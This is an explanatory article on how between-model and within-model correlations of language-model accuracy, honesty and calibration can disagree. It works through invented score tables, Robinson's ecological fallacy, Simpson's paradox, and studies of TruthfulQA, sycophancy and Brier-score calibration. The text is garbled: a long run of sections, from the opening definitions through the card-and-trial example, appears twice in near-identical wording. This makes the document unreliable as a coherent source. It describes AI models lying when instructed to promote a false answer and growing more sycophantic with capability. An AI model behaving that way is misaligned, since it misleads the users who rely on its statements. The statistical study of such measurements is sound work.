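# Between-model and within-model correlations of honesty, calibration and accuracy in language models

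## Two correlations and how they can disagree

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. Researchers grade models' answers to questions for accuracy (whether they are right), honesty (whether the model states what it believes) and calibration (whether its confidence matches how often it is right). They usually use a correlation, a number between −1 and +1, to measure how two of these grades are related. It is positive when the two tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and close to zero when there is little or no straight-line relation between them.

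Asking whether accuracy and honesty go together can mean two things. A hospital choosing between ten models needs to know whether the more accurate models are also more honest and better calibrated, which requires comparing models. A doctor at that hospital deciding which of one model's answers to trust needs to know whether the model is more honest and better calibrated on the sort of question it usually gets right, which requires comparing questions within that model. People often use a single number for both decisions, but the two correlations can have opposite signs.

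### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly: 7 right out of 10 is 70%.

Honesty requires a second measurement, because a false answer may be a mistake or a lie. A model's belief here means the answer it gives consistently when asked neutrally, without pressure to say something else. Suppose a model believes the capital of Australia is Canberra, because it answers "Canberra" every time a tester asks neutrally. The tester then instructs the model to promote Sydney no matter what, and a customer asks the same question. If the model answers "Sydney", that is a lie, meaning a statement that contradicts the model's own belief and is made so that the receiver will accept it. The same answer in the script of a play would not be a lie, since nobody is meant to accept it. A second model that always answers "Sydney", with or without pressure, is wrong but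 honest, because honesty is agreement between what a model states and what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. In honesty tests, accuracy means the share of elicited beliefs that are true, so the second model gets no credit for accuracy on this question and full credit for honesty.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and results. A model that puts 80% confidence on each of 50 answers and gets 40 of them right is well calibrated at that level. The model may state its confidence, or testers may measure it in some other way.

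The expected calibration error (ECE) is one of two common summary scores. To compute it, a tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them (75%) right, a gap of 15 points. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 of them (60%) right, so there is no gap. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

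The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome for each answer, averaged over all answers. The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a correct answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. The model above scores 0.222 over its 100 answers.

Another model might also get 69 of the 100 right but put 69% confidence on every answer. Its ECE would be zero, and its Brier score would be 0.214, slightly better than the first model's. But its confidence wouldn't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence does this, whatever the average level of confidence. The first model has a little discrimination, since its confident answers are right more often than its less confident ones.

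A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. With 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions, the rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

Lower values of ECE and the Brier score are better, so a negative correlation between accuracy and ECE means that higher accuracy goes with better calibration.

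### Three correlations from nine points

Test results for language models can be grouped at several levels. Each question belongs to a domain, such as law, or to a language. Each model answers questions in many domains and belongs to a family, a series of related models from one developer. Anyone computing a correlation has to choose a level, and the choice can change the result.

In a between-model correlation, each data point is one model's average score. In a within-model correlation, all the data come from one model, and each data point is a question, a domain or some other context. A pooled correlation uses all the model-and-question pairs at once, which mixes the between-model and within-model correlations.

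Statisticians have long dealt with data of this shape outside computing. In *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024) use the example of people with HIV whose doctors repeatedly counted two kinds of immune cell, CD4 and CD8. A doctor might care about either of two correlations between these counts. The between-patient correlation relates patients' underlying levels of the two counts, while the within-patient correlation relates fluctuations in the two counts in the same person.

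An invented example shows how far apart the numbers can lie. Three models each have an accuracy score and an honesty score, in per cent, in three domains:

| Model | Law (accuracy, honesty) | History (accuracy, honesty) | Medicine (accuracy, honesty) | Average (accuracy, honesty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 60 | 50, 55 | 60, 50 | 50, 55 |
| B | 55, 72 | 65, 67 | 75, 62 | 65, 67 |
| C | 70, 84 | 80, 79 | 90, 74 | 80, 79 |

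In the last column, accuracy rises by 15 points and honesty by 12 from each model to the next, so the between-model correlation is +1. Along each row, accuracy rises by 10 points and honesty falls by 5 from each domain to the next, so the correlation within each of the three models is −1. The pooled correlation across all nine points is about +0.55.

A hospital that reads only the pooled figure will pick C, which is the right choice because C beats A and B on both scores in every domain. But C is less honest in medicine than in any other domain, even though it is most accurate there. A doctor who reads the same figure may wrongly conclude that C is most honest in medicine.

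### Where the pooled number comes from

The pooled correlation is a mixture of the other two, and a formula gives the recipe:

pooled r = η(x) η(y) × between-model r + √(1 − η(x)²) √(1 − η(y)²) × within-model r

Here x is accuracy, y is honesty, and η² (eta squared) is the share of a score's variance that lies between models rather than between the domains of one model.

The nine accuracy scores from the three models average 65. Their squared distances from 65 add up to 1,950, and differences between model averages account for 1,350 of that, or 69%. For honesty, they account for 864 of 1,014, or 85%. The square roots of these shares are 0.832 and 0.923. The between-model part is therefore 0.832 × 0.923 × (+1) = 0.768, the within-model part is √0.308 × √0.148 × (−1) = −0.213, and the sum is about 0.55.

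Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) contains the same formula, solved for the between-group correlation. The R manual page for *statsBy*, a function that calculates all three correlations, gives it in nearly the form above.

The within-model r in the formula is the correlation of all the scores pooled together, each taken as a deviation from its own model's average. Averaging the models' separate correlations can give a different result. The between-model r weights each model by its number of data points. Robinson tested the effect of such weighting in census data and got a correlation of 0.946 with it and 0.944 without it.

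Some authors replace η² in the formula with a different quantity. Tu and colleagues use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of variance between groups in the underlying population rather than in the sample. This substitution is harmless with thousands of questions per model, but it introduces error with only a few, because chance variation in each model's average inflates the observed differences between models. *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026) gives the observed share as (1 + (n − 1) × ICC) / n for groups of n data points each. With a true ICC of 0.5 and only three domains per model, the observed share is two-thirds. The split is exact for groups of any size if the analyst calculates the shares from the data in hand.

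The formula shows how much the pooled correlation depends on the test's design. Suppose testers replace the three domains with more varied ones, so that each model's scores vary twice as much around the same averages. Model A now has (30, 65), (50, 55) and (70, 45), and the scores of B and C spread out in the same way. The between-model correlation is still +1 and the within-model correlations are still −1, but the pooled correlation drops from +0.55 to −0.05. Keeping the old domains and choosing three models half as far apart would lower it by the same amount. Tu and colleagues explain that, in general, the pooled correlation is close to the between-group correlation when groups differ a lot, close to the within-group correlation when they differ little, and halfway between the two when both ICCs are 0.5.

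A pooled correlation also looks better supported than it is. Testing thirty models on a thousand questions gives 30,000 data points, but the sample size for the between-model correlation is only thirty. R Documentation therefore bases the significance of the between-group correlation on the number of groups alone.

### Census regions

Sociologists of Robinson's time often lacked data on individuals, so they correlated percentages for districts, cities or states and used the results to draw conclusions about people. Robinson used the 1930 United States census to check this practice. Among people aged ten and over, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, but 0.946 across the percentages for the nine census regions.

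In the second case, the two correlations have opposite signs. About 10% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3% of the native-born, so the correlation across individuals between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive, at 0.118. Across the nine regions it was −0.619, meaning that regions with a larger share of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy.

Robinson's explanation also applies to language models. The percentages of people in a region who are foreign-born and who are illiterate don't determine how many people are both. Similarly, if a model holds true beliefs on 70 of 100 questions and makes honest statements on 60, the number of questions where it does both could be anywhere from 30 to 60. At 30, the model is honest on every question where its belief is false and on fewer than half of those where its belief is true, and the within-model correlation is −0.53. At 60, all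 its honest statements are on questions where its belief is true, and the correlation is +0.80. A leaderboard would show 70 and 60 in both cases, and adding other models to it would not help determine which case holds.

Robinson wrote that correlations between groups cannot stand in for correlations between individuals. The mistake of using them that way is now called the ecological fallacy. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea back at least to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1939 and the name to the sociologist Hanan Selvin in 1958.

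Robinson also found stronger correlations when the groups were coarser. The correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.946 across the nine regions and 0.773 across the 48 states, while the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was −0.619 across regions and −0.526 across states. For the same reason, averages for whole model families will probably correlate more strongly than averages for single models, but the stronger correlation would be no better as a guide to single answers.

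### A pack of cards and a medical trial

Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, examined the effect of merging two tables into one. The first example is a pack of cards that a baby has played with, leaving some of them dirty. An investigator wants to know whether a card's colour is associated with being a court card (king, queen or jack) or a plain one, and also records which cards are dirty. Among the dirty cards, 8 of 12 red cards are plain, compared with 5 of 8 black cards. Among the clean cards, 12 of 14 red cards are plain, compared with 15 of 18 black cards. Red cards are more often plain in both groups, but in the whole pack 20 of the 26 cards of each colour are plain, so colour and card type are not associated.

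Simpson then kept the numbers and changed the labels. The piles became men and women, and the cards became treated and untreated patients who lived or died. Among men, 43% of the untreated and 38% of the treated died. Among women, the figures were 60% and 56%. With men and women combined, half of the untreated and half of the treated died. The whole pack gives the sensible answer for the cards, but Simpson thought one could hardly reject a treatment that helps both men and women. Because the figures are the same in both examples, an investigator cannot determine from them alone whether to rely on the combined table or the separate ones.

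In Simpson's tables the association only vanishes. *The quantification of Simpson's paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* credits a later author, Blyth, with showing that merging data can even produce a strong association in the opposite direction. For test scores, a Simpson's reversal is a relation that holds in the pooled data but disappears or changes sign within every group, or one that holds within every group but disappears or changes sign in the pooled data. Models A, B and C show a full reversal, with a correlation of +0.55 in the pooled data and −1 within each model. A reversal is a pattern in data, whereas the ecological fallacy is the error of assuming that a figure for groups must hold within them. A person can commit this error even when there is no reversal.

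*Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan, 2024) reports reversals in about 4.3% of small tables filled with random probabilities. It cites earlier methods of drawing the probabilities that give about 1.7% and 2.7%. I would not use these as rates for real tests, because a reversal requires groups that differ, and language models differ from each other far more than groups in a random table have to.

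## Two correlations and how they can disagree

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Researchers grade a model's answers to questions for accuracy (whether they are right), honesty (whether the model states what it believes) and calibration (whether its confidence matches how often it is right). To see whether two of these grades go together, researchers usually compute a correlation, a number between −1 and +1. It is positive when the two grades rise together, negative when one falls as the other rises, and close to zero when there is no straight-line relation between them.

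The question "Do accuracy and honesty go together?" can mean two things. A hospital choosing between ten models wants to know whether the more accurate models are also more honest and better calibrated, which requires comparing models. A doctor at that hospital, deciding which of one model's answers to trust, wants to know whether that model is more honest and better calibrated on the sort of question it usually gets right. This requires comparing questions within the model. People often use a single number for both decisions, but the two correlations can have opposite signs.

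### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly: 7 right out of 10 is 70%.

Honesty requires a second measurement, of what the model believes, because a false answer may be a mistake or a lie. A model's belief here is the answer it gives consistently when asked neutrally, with no pressure to say something else. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" every time a tester neutrally asks for the capital of Australia. The tester then instructs it to promote Sydney at any cost, and a customer asks the same question. If the model answers "Sydney", it is lying, because it contradicts its own belief in order to make the customer accept the answer. Writing "Sydney" in the script of a play would not be a lie. A second model that answers "Sydney" every time, with or without pressure, is wrong but honest, because what it states agrees with what it believes. In honesty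 tests, accuracy means the share of elicited beliefs that are true, so the second model gets full credit for honesty on this question and none for accuracy.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that puts 80% confidence on each of 50 answers and gets 40 of them right is well calibrated at that level. The model may state its confidence, or testers may measure it in another way.

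The expected calibration error (ECE) is one of two common summary scores for calibration. To compute it, a tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 90% and it gets 45 right (75%), a gap of 15 percentage points. On the other 40 its confidence is 60% and it gets 24 right (60%), so there is no gap. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

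The Brier score is calculated by squaring the difference between confidence and outcome for each answer, then averaging over all answers. The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. The model above has a Brier score of 0.222 over its 100 answers.

Suppose another model also gets 69 of the 100 right but puts 69% confidence on every answer. Its ECE is zero, and its Brier score of 0.214 is slightly better than the first model's. But it has no discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of its average confidence. The first model has a little discrimination, since its high-confidence answers are right more often than its low-confidence ones.

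A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or replying "I don't know". The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. With 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions, the rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

Lower values of ECE and the Brier score are better, so a negative correlation between accuracy and ECE means that higher accuracy goes with better calibration.

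### Three correlations from nine points

Test results for language models are grouped at several levels. Each question belongs to a domain, such as law, or to a language. Each model answers questions in many domains and belongs to a family, a series of related models from one developer. Anyone computing a correlation has to choose a level, and the choice can change the result.

In a between-model correlation, each data point is one model's average scores. In a within-model correlation, all the data come from one model, and each data point is a question, a domain or some other context. A pooled correlation treats every model-and-question pair as a data point, which mixes the between-model and within-model correlations.

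Data with this structure are common outside computing. In *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024) give the example of people with HIV whose doctors repeatedly counted two kinds of immune cell, CD4 and CD8. A doctor might care about the between-patient correlation, which relates patients' underlying levels of the two counts, or the within-patient correlation, which relates the ups and downs of the two counts in the same person.

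An invented example shows how far apart the numbers can lie. Three models each have an accuracy score and an honesty score, in per cent, in three domains:

| Model | Law (accuracy, honesty) | History (accuracy, honesty) | Medicine (accuracy, honesty) | Average (accuracy, honesty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 60 | 50, 55 | 60, 50 | 50, 55 |
| B | 55, 72 | 65, 67 | 75, 62 | 65, 67 |
| C | 70, 84 | 80, 79 | 90, 74 | 80, 79 |

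Down the last column, each step from one model to the next adds 15 points of accuracy and 12 points of honesty, so the between-model correlation is +1. Along any row, each step to the next domain adds 10 points of accuracy and subtracts 5 points of honesty, so the correlation within each of the three models is −1. The pooled correlation across all nine points is about +0.55.

A hospital that reads only the pooled figure will pick C, the most accurate model, and this is the right choice because C beats A and B on both accuracy and honesty in every domain. But C is least honest in medicine, where it is most accurate, so a doctor who reads the same figure may wrongly conclude that C is most honest there.

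### Where the pooled number comes from

The pooled correlation is a mixture of the other two, and a formula gives the recipe:

pooled r = η(x) η(y) × between-model r + √(1 − η(x)²) √(1 − η(y)²) × within-model r

Here x is accuracy, y is honesty, and η² (eta squared) is the share of a score's variance that lies between models rather than between the domains of one model.

Average accuracy across the three models is 65. The squared distances of the nine accuracy scores from 65 add up to 1,950, and differences between model averages account for 1,350 of that, or 69%. For honesty, they account for 864 of 1,014, or 85%. The square roots of these shares are 0.832 and 0.923, so the between-model part of the correlation is 0.832 × 0.923 × (+1) = 0.768. The within-model part uses the remaining shares and is √0.308 × √0.148 × (−1) = −0.213. The two parts add up to an overall correlation of about 0.55.

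The sociologist Robinson published the same equation in 1950, solved for the between-group correlation, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. The R manual page for *statsBy*, a function that calculates all three correlations, gives it in nearly the form above.

The within-model r in the formula is calculated by subtracting each model's average from its scores, then correlating the deviations from all models together. Averaging the models' separate correlations can give a different result. The between-model r weights each model by its number of data points. Robinson tested the effect of this kind of weighting in census data and got a correlation of 0.946 with it and 0.944 without it.

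Tu and colleagues replace η² in the formula with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of variance that lies between groups in the underlying population rather than in the sample. This substitution is harmless with thousands of questions per model, but with only a few, chance variation in each model's average inflates the observed differences between models. *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026) gives the observed between-group share as (1 + (n − 1) × ICC) / n for groups of n data points each. With a true ICC of 0.5 and only three domains per model, the observed share is two-thirds. The split is exact for groups of any size if the analyst calculates the shares from the observed data.

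The formula also shows how much the pooled correlation depends on the design of the test. Suppose testers swap the three domains for more varied ones, so that each model's scores vary twice as much around the same averages. Model A now has (30, 65), (50, 55) and (70, 45), and the scores of B and C spread out in the same way. The between-model correlation is still +1 and the within-model correlations are still −1, but the pooled correlation drops from +0.55 to −0.05. Keeping the old domains and choosing three models half as far apart has the same effect. More generally, Tu and colleagues explain that the pooled correlation is close to the between-group correlation when groups differ a lot and close to the within-group correlation when they differ little, and that it is the average of the two only when both ICCs are 0.5.

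A pooled correlation can also look better supported than it is. Testing thirty models on a thousand questions gives 30,000 data points, but only thirty for the between-model correlation. R Documentation therefore bases the significance of the between-group correlation on the number of groups alone.

### Census regions

In Robinson's time, sociologists often lacked data on individuals, so they correlated percentages for districts, cities or states and drew conclusions about individuals. Robinson used the 1930 United States census to compare correlations across individuals with correlations across areas. Among people aged ten and over, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals but 0.946 when calculated from the percentages for the nine census regions.

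In the second case, the two correlations had opposite signs. About 10% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3% of the native-born, so the correlation across individuals between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive, at 0.118. Across the nine regions it was −0.619, meaning that regions with a larger share of immigrants tended to have less illiteracy.

The two correlations can disagree because a region's percentages fix how many people are foreign-born and how many are illiterate, but not how many are both. The same is true of language models. If a model holds true beliefs on 70 of 100 questions and makes honest statements on 60, it could be both right and honest on any number of questions from 30 to 60. At 30, the model is honest on every question where its belief is false and on fewer than half of those where its belief is true, and the within-model correlation is −0.53.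 At 60, all its honest statements fall on questions where its belief is true, and the correlation is +0.80. A leaderboard would show the same two scores, 70 and 60, in both cases, and adding more models to it would not settle which case holds.

Robinson wrote that correlations between groups cannot substitute for correlations between individuals. The mistake of using them that way is now called the ecological fallacy. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea back at least to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1939 and the name to the sociologist Hanan Selvin in 1958.

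Robinson also found stronger correlations when the groups were coarser. The correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.946 across the nine regions but 0.773 across the 48 states, and the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was −0.619 across regions but −0.526 across states. For the same reason, averages over whole families of models will probably correlate more strongly than averages over single models, but the stronger correlation would be no better as a guide to single answers.

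### A pack of cards and a medical trial

A year later, Simpson (1951), in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, examined what happens when two tables are merged. In the first example, a baby has played with a pack of cards and left some of them dirty. An investigator wants to know whether colour is associated with being a court card (king, queen or knave) or a plain one, and also records which cards are dirty, in case it matters. Red cards are plain more often than black ones among both the dirty cards (8 of 12 against 5 of 8) and the clean cards (12 of 14 against 15 of 18). But in the whole pack, 20 of the 26 cards of each colour are plain, so there is no association.

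Simpson then kept the numbers but relabeled the piles as men and women, and the cards as treated or untreated patients who lived or died. Among men, 43% of the untreated and 38% of the treated died. Among women, the figures were 60% and 56%. When men and women were combined, half of each treatment group died. The sensible answer for the cards comes from the whole pack, but Simpson thought one can hardly reject a treatment that helps both men and women. Since the figures are identical in the two examples, the investigator could not calculate from them which table to believe.

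In these tables the association vanishes but does not reverse. *The quantification of Simpson's paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory* credits a later author, Blyth, with showing that merged data can even have a strong association in the opposite direction. The term Simpson's reversal covers both cases. It applies when a relation holds in the aggregate but disappears or changes sign inside every group, or when it holds inside every group but disappears or changes sign in the aggregate. Models A, B and C show a full reversal, with a correlation of +0.55 in the pooled data and −1 inside each model. A reversal is a pattern in data, while the ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a figure for groups must also hold inside them. A person can make that mistake even when there is no reversal.

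In *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*, Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024) filled small tables with random probabilities and found a reversal in about 4.3% of them. Other ways of drawing the random numbers give 1.7% or 2.7%. These rates don't tell us much about real tests, because a reversal needs groups that differ, and people who compare language models often pick ones of very different ability.

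Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan also discuss the standard advice for choosing between the tables, which is to ask what causes what. If a patient's sex influences both the choice of treatment and the chance of recovery, the comparison should be between patients of the same sex. But if a grower compares the yields of dark and light plants, and colour influences height, which in turn influences yield, then looking at tall and short plants separately removes part of the effect the grower wants to measure, so the merged table is the right one. They doubt that such cases are this clear, since a plant's genes may determine both its colour and its height. They show that the separate tables give the right direction if the variables have a hidden common cause with only two values, but that either answer can be right if it has three or more.

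### Typists

Kurz quotes an example from psychology by the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. People who type faster tend to make fewer mistakes, because practice improves both speed and precision, but any one typist who tries to go faster will make more.

Good evidence supports the first half. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, had 168,960 volunteers copy fifteen sentences each. Speed correlated at −0.21 with the share of errors left in the text and at −0.36 with the share of keypresses spent on corrections. The fastest tenth of the typists left errors in 0.71% of their text, and the slowest tenth in 1.78%. These correlations treat each volunteer as one data point, so they don't measure what happens when one person speeds up.

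Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, point to the trade-off between speed and accuracy, a well-established finding in cognitive psychology. Faster people are generally more accurate, but each person becomes less accurate when trying to be fast and slower when trying to be accurate. Kurz simulated 50 typists on 50 occasions each to show both patterns in one data set. The correlation between speed and errors was about −0.7 across typists and about +0.3 within typists. On this view, there is no single correlation between typing speed and typing errors.

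The correlation can also differ from one individual to another. Kievit and colleagues constructed data on coffee and neuroticism in which the correlation is 0.88 overall, 0.86 among men and −0.85 among women. An average within-model correlation near zero could likewise come from ten models whose correlations are all near zero, or from five with strongly positive correlations and five with strongly negative ones.

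### A reversal in real language models

Reversals also occur in measurements of real language models. One case doesn't concern honesty but has the same structure as the invented example. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (Idris, Mitra and Eiselen, January 2026) examines how to choose a language to train a model on when the language of interest has too little data. The best candidate predictor was the cosine gap, which measures how much more alike a model's internal representations are for a sentence and its translation than for sentences paired at random. The study covered three small models and twelve African languages, with 132 language pairs per model for the task of picking out names and dates in a text.

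Within each model, the cosine gap predicted the score in the new language, with correlations from +0.37 to +0.60. Over all 396 points together, the correlation was −0.18. The sign flipped because the models differed in their averages. AfriBERTa had the largest average gap and the worst average score, and Serengeti showed the opposite pattern. Anyone who relied on the pooled correlation would have concluded that a larger gap predicts a lower score, and would have chosen the wrong training languages for all three models.

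### Why neither correlation implies the other

The between-model correlation describes how models' averages differ from each other, while the within-model correlation describes how a model's individual scores differ from its own average. Any set of averages can occur with any set of deviations, as long as the resulting scores stay between 0 and 100. R Documentation's *withinBetween* is an artificial data set made to illustrate this. Its nine variables combine each within-group correlation of +1, 0 or −1 with each between-group correlation of +1, 0 or −1.

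The table above shows that C is more accurate and more honest than A, and also that C is less honest in medicine, where it is more accurate. These findings do not contradict each other. The between-model and within-model correlations can also have different causes. Kievit and colleagues borrow an example in which coffee makes everyone who drinks it more neurotic, but heavy coffee drinkers are less neurotic than other people because those who worry little about their health drink more of it. A developer's budget and training methods differ between language models but are fixed within each one. The questions each model answers vary in difficulty, but when all the models take the same test, that variation cannot explain why their averages differ.

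Neither correlation shows whether training model A until it is as accurate as C will also make it as honest, because C may be honest for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. For human subjects, Kievit and colleagues advise intervening on the individual and measuring again. The same advice applies to language models, where it means training A further and repeating both tests.

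## Truthfulness and calibration scores set against general capability

When a larger model scores higher on a safety benchmark, its developer can advertise the gain as progress in safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called this "safetywashing" in their paper *Safetywashing* and introduced a method for finding the benchmarks that allow it. They measured how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlate with general capability across models.

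### One capability score per model

Ren and colleagues began with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. A model's capability score is its value on this sum, which is called the first principal component.

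A single capability score can summarize twelve benchmarks only if scores on them tend to rise together. The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models, which have been further trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, and 78.3% among 27 base models, which lack that training. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.675 in the chat models. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the first component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12 = 70.2% of the variance, close to the actual 70.8%. The capability score misses the remaining 29% of the variation in the chat models' ability.

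Finally, Ren and colleagues correlated the capability score with each safety score across models. They used Spearman's correlation, an ordinary correlation between ranks, so only the order of the models matters. They reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer, and treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

The models are all open and date from 2023 and early 2024, such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. GPT-4o appears only in an appendix, where its capability score is well above all the others. The correlations may not hold for the much more capable models of late 2026.

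### Truthfulness and sycophancy

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. It measures truthfulness, or whether a model's statements match the world, while a later benchmark, MASK, compares a model's statements with its own beliefs. Ren and colleagues found that chat models' scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA correlated with capability at +0.81.

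More capable models tended to be more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated the user's preferred answer. The correlation between capability and the safety score for sycophancy was −0.67 among chat models and −0.66 among base models. A developer who picked the most capable of these models would probably get better answers about misconceptions but also more sycophancy.

The TruthfulQA result also depends on how the tester scores it. Ren and colleagues had models write their own answers, and GPT-4o graded them for truth and for informativeness. The correlations with capability were:

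| TruthfulQA score | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | +0.70 | +0.81 |
| Written answers: truth | +0.75 | +0.33 |
| Written answers: informativeness | −0.49 | +0.23 |
| Written answers: truth × informativeness | +0.50 | +0.73 |

Among chat models, the correlation between truthfulness and general capability drops from +0.81 to +0.33 when the models write their own answers and are graded only on truth. One possible reason is that "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a weak model can get a high truth score by often declining to answer. Multiplying the truth score by an informativeness score removes that advantage.

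In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. They attributed this to larger models learning their training text better, including its misconceptions. When they changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. They had also selected some of the original questions by dropping those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which may have put large models at a disadvantage. Within three years, more capable models were doing better on the same questions.

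### Why two calibration scores disagree

For calibration, Ren and colleagues replaced the capability score with accuracy on the same questions. Among chat models on MMLU, accuracy correlated at 0.955 with calibration measured by the Brier score, but at only 0.20 with calibration measured by root-mean-square calibration error (RMSCE). RMSCE resembles ECE, but it is the square root of the average squared gap across bins rather than the average gap. A positive correlation means that more accurate models have better calibration scores. The correlations for image classifiers were similar, at 0.985 and 0.15.

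The two scores disagree because the Brier score is the sum of two terms. Suppose a model gives a group of answers with confidence c, and a share a of them is correct. Each correct answer adds (1 − c)² and each wrong one adds c², so the average is:

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is the calibration term, and its average over all answers is the square of RMSCE. The second is the refinement term, which depends on how often the answers are right and not on the confidence attached to them.

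The overconfident model from the previous section gave 60 answers at 90% confidence and got 75% of them right. It gave another 40 at 60% confidence and got 60% of them right. Its calibration term is 0.6 × 0.15² = 0.0135, and its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.2085. These sum to a Brier score of 0.222, of which miscalibration accounts for only 6%.

Three more invented models show what happens in a comparison. Each puts the same confidence on all its answers:

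| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMSCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| E | 75% | 80% | 0.0025 | 0.1875 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| F | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Calibration gets worse from D to F, but the Brier score improves because the refinement term falls by 0.15 while the calibration term rises by only 0.01. Using the Brier score to rank these models by calibration would therefore put F first, although it is the worst calibrated.

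The Brier score works much better for comparing calibration methods on one model. Suppose a developer corrects the overconfident model by lowering its 90% confidence to 75%. The Brier score falls from 0.222 to 0.2085. The model's answers and the refinement term stay the same, so the whole improvement comes from calibration. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration in this setting, but they call its use across models highly misleading and recommend RMSCE for both purposes. Comparing models of equal accuracy would also remove much of the problem with using the Brier score across models.

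The refinement term depends on discrimination as well as accuracy. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and is 70% confident in every answer has a refinement term of 0.21. If it is instead 100% confident in 50 answers, all of them correct, and 40% confident in the other 50, of which 20 are correct, its accuracy is still 70% but the term drops to 0.12.

The formula above also gives the same refinement term, 0.21, to models with 30% and 70% accuracy if each uses a single confidence level. Ren and colleagues' Brier score avoids this because it averages the squared errors over all the answer options, not just the chosen one. On four-option questions, a calibrated model that spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other three options scores about 0.187 at 30% accuracy and 0.12 at 70%. This score keeps improving as accuracy rises above chance, which helps explain why it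 correlates so highly with accuracy in a sample that includes very weak models.

Ren and colleagues also applied temperature tuning, which rescales each model's confidence to improve its calibration. If the calibration term shrinks, the refinement term makes up even more of the Brier score. As expected, the Brier score's correlation with MMLU accuracy rose from 0.955 to 0.999. RMSCE's correlation with accuracy went from 0.20 to −0.08.

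The low correlation for RMSCE is less certain than the high one for the Brier score. Before tuning, the RMSCE correlation was 0.39 on medical exam questions and 0.48 on questions about everyday physical situations, which is above Ren and colleagues' threshold for a low correlation. Even if the 26 chat models were independent, a correlation of 0.20 would have a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.55, and eight of them come from the same Qwen 1.5 family.

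### What a high correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues concluded that, for chat models, TruthfulQA seems to measure only accuracy. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), a response by two of the benchmark's creators and a colleague, argues that a model's score depends on both its background knowledge and its "truthful orientation", roughly its tendency to give the true answer when it knows one. If every developer trained its models to have a strong truthful orientation, most of the remaining differences between models would come from knowledge, so scores would correlate highly with capability even though the benchmark still measured both knowledge and truthful orientation.

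Suppose three models have learned the true answers to 50%, 60% and 70% of the questions but give those answers only 60% of the time and otherwise repeat a popular myth. They score 30, 36 and 42. Further training then gets them to give the answers they have learned 90% of the time, and their scores rise to 45, 54 and 63. Every score has gone up by half although the models have learned no new answers, but the correlation between the share of answers learned and the score is +1 both before and after.

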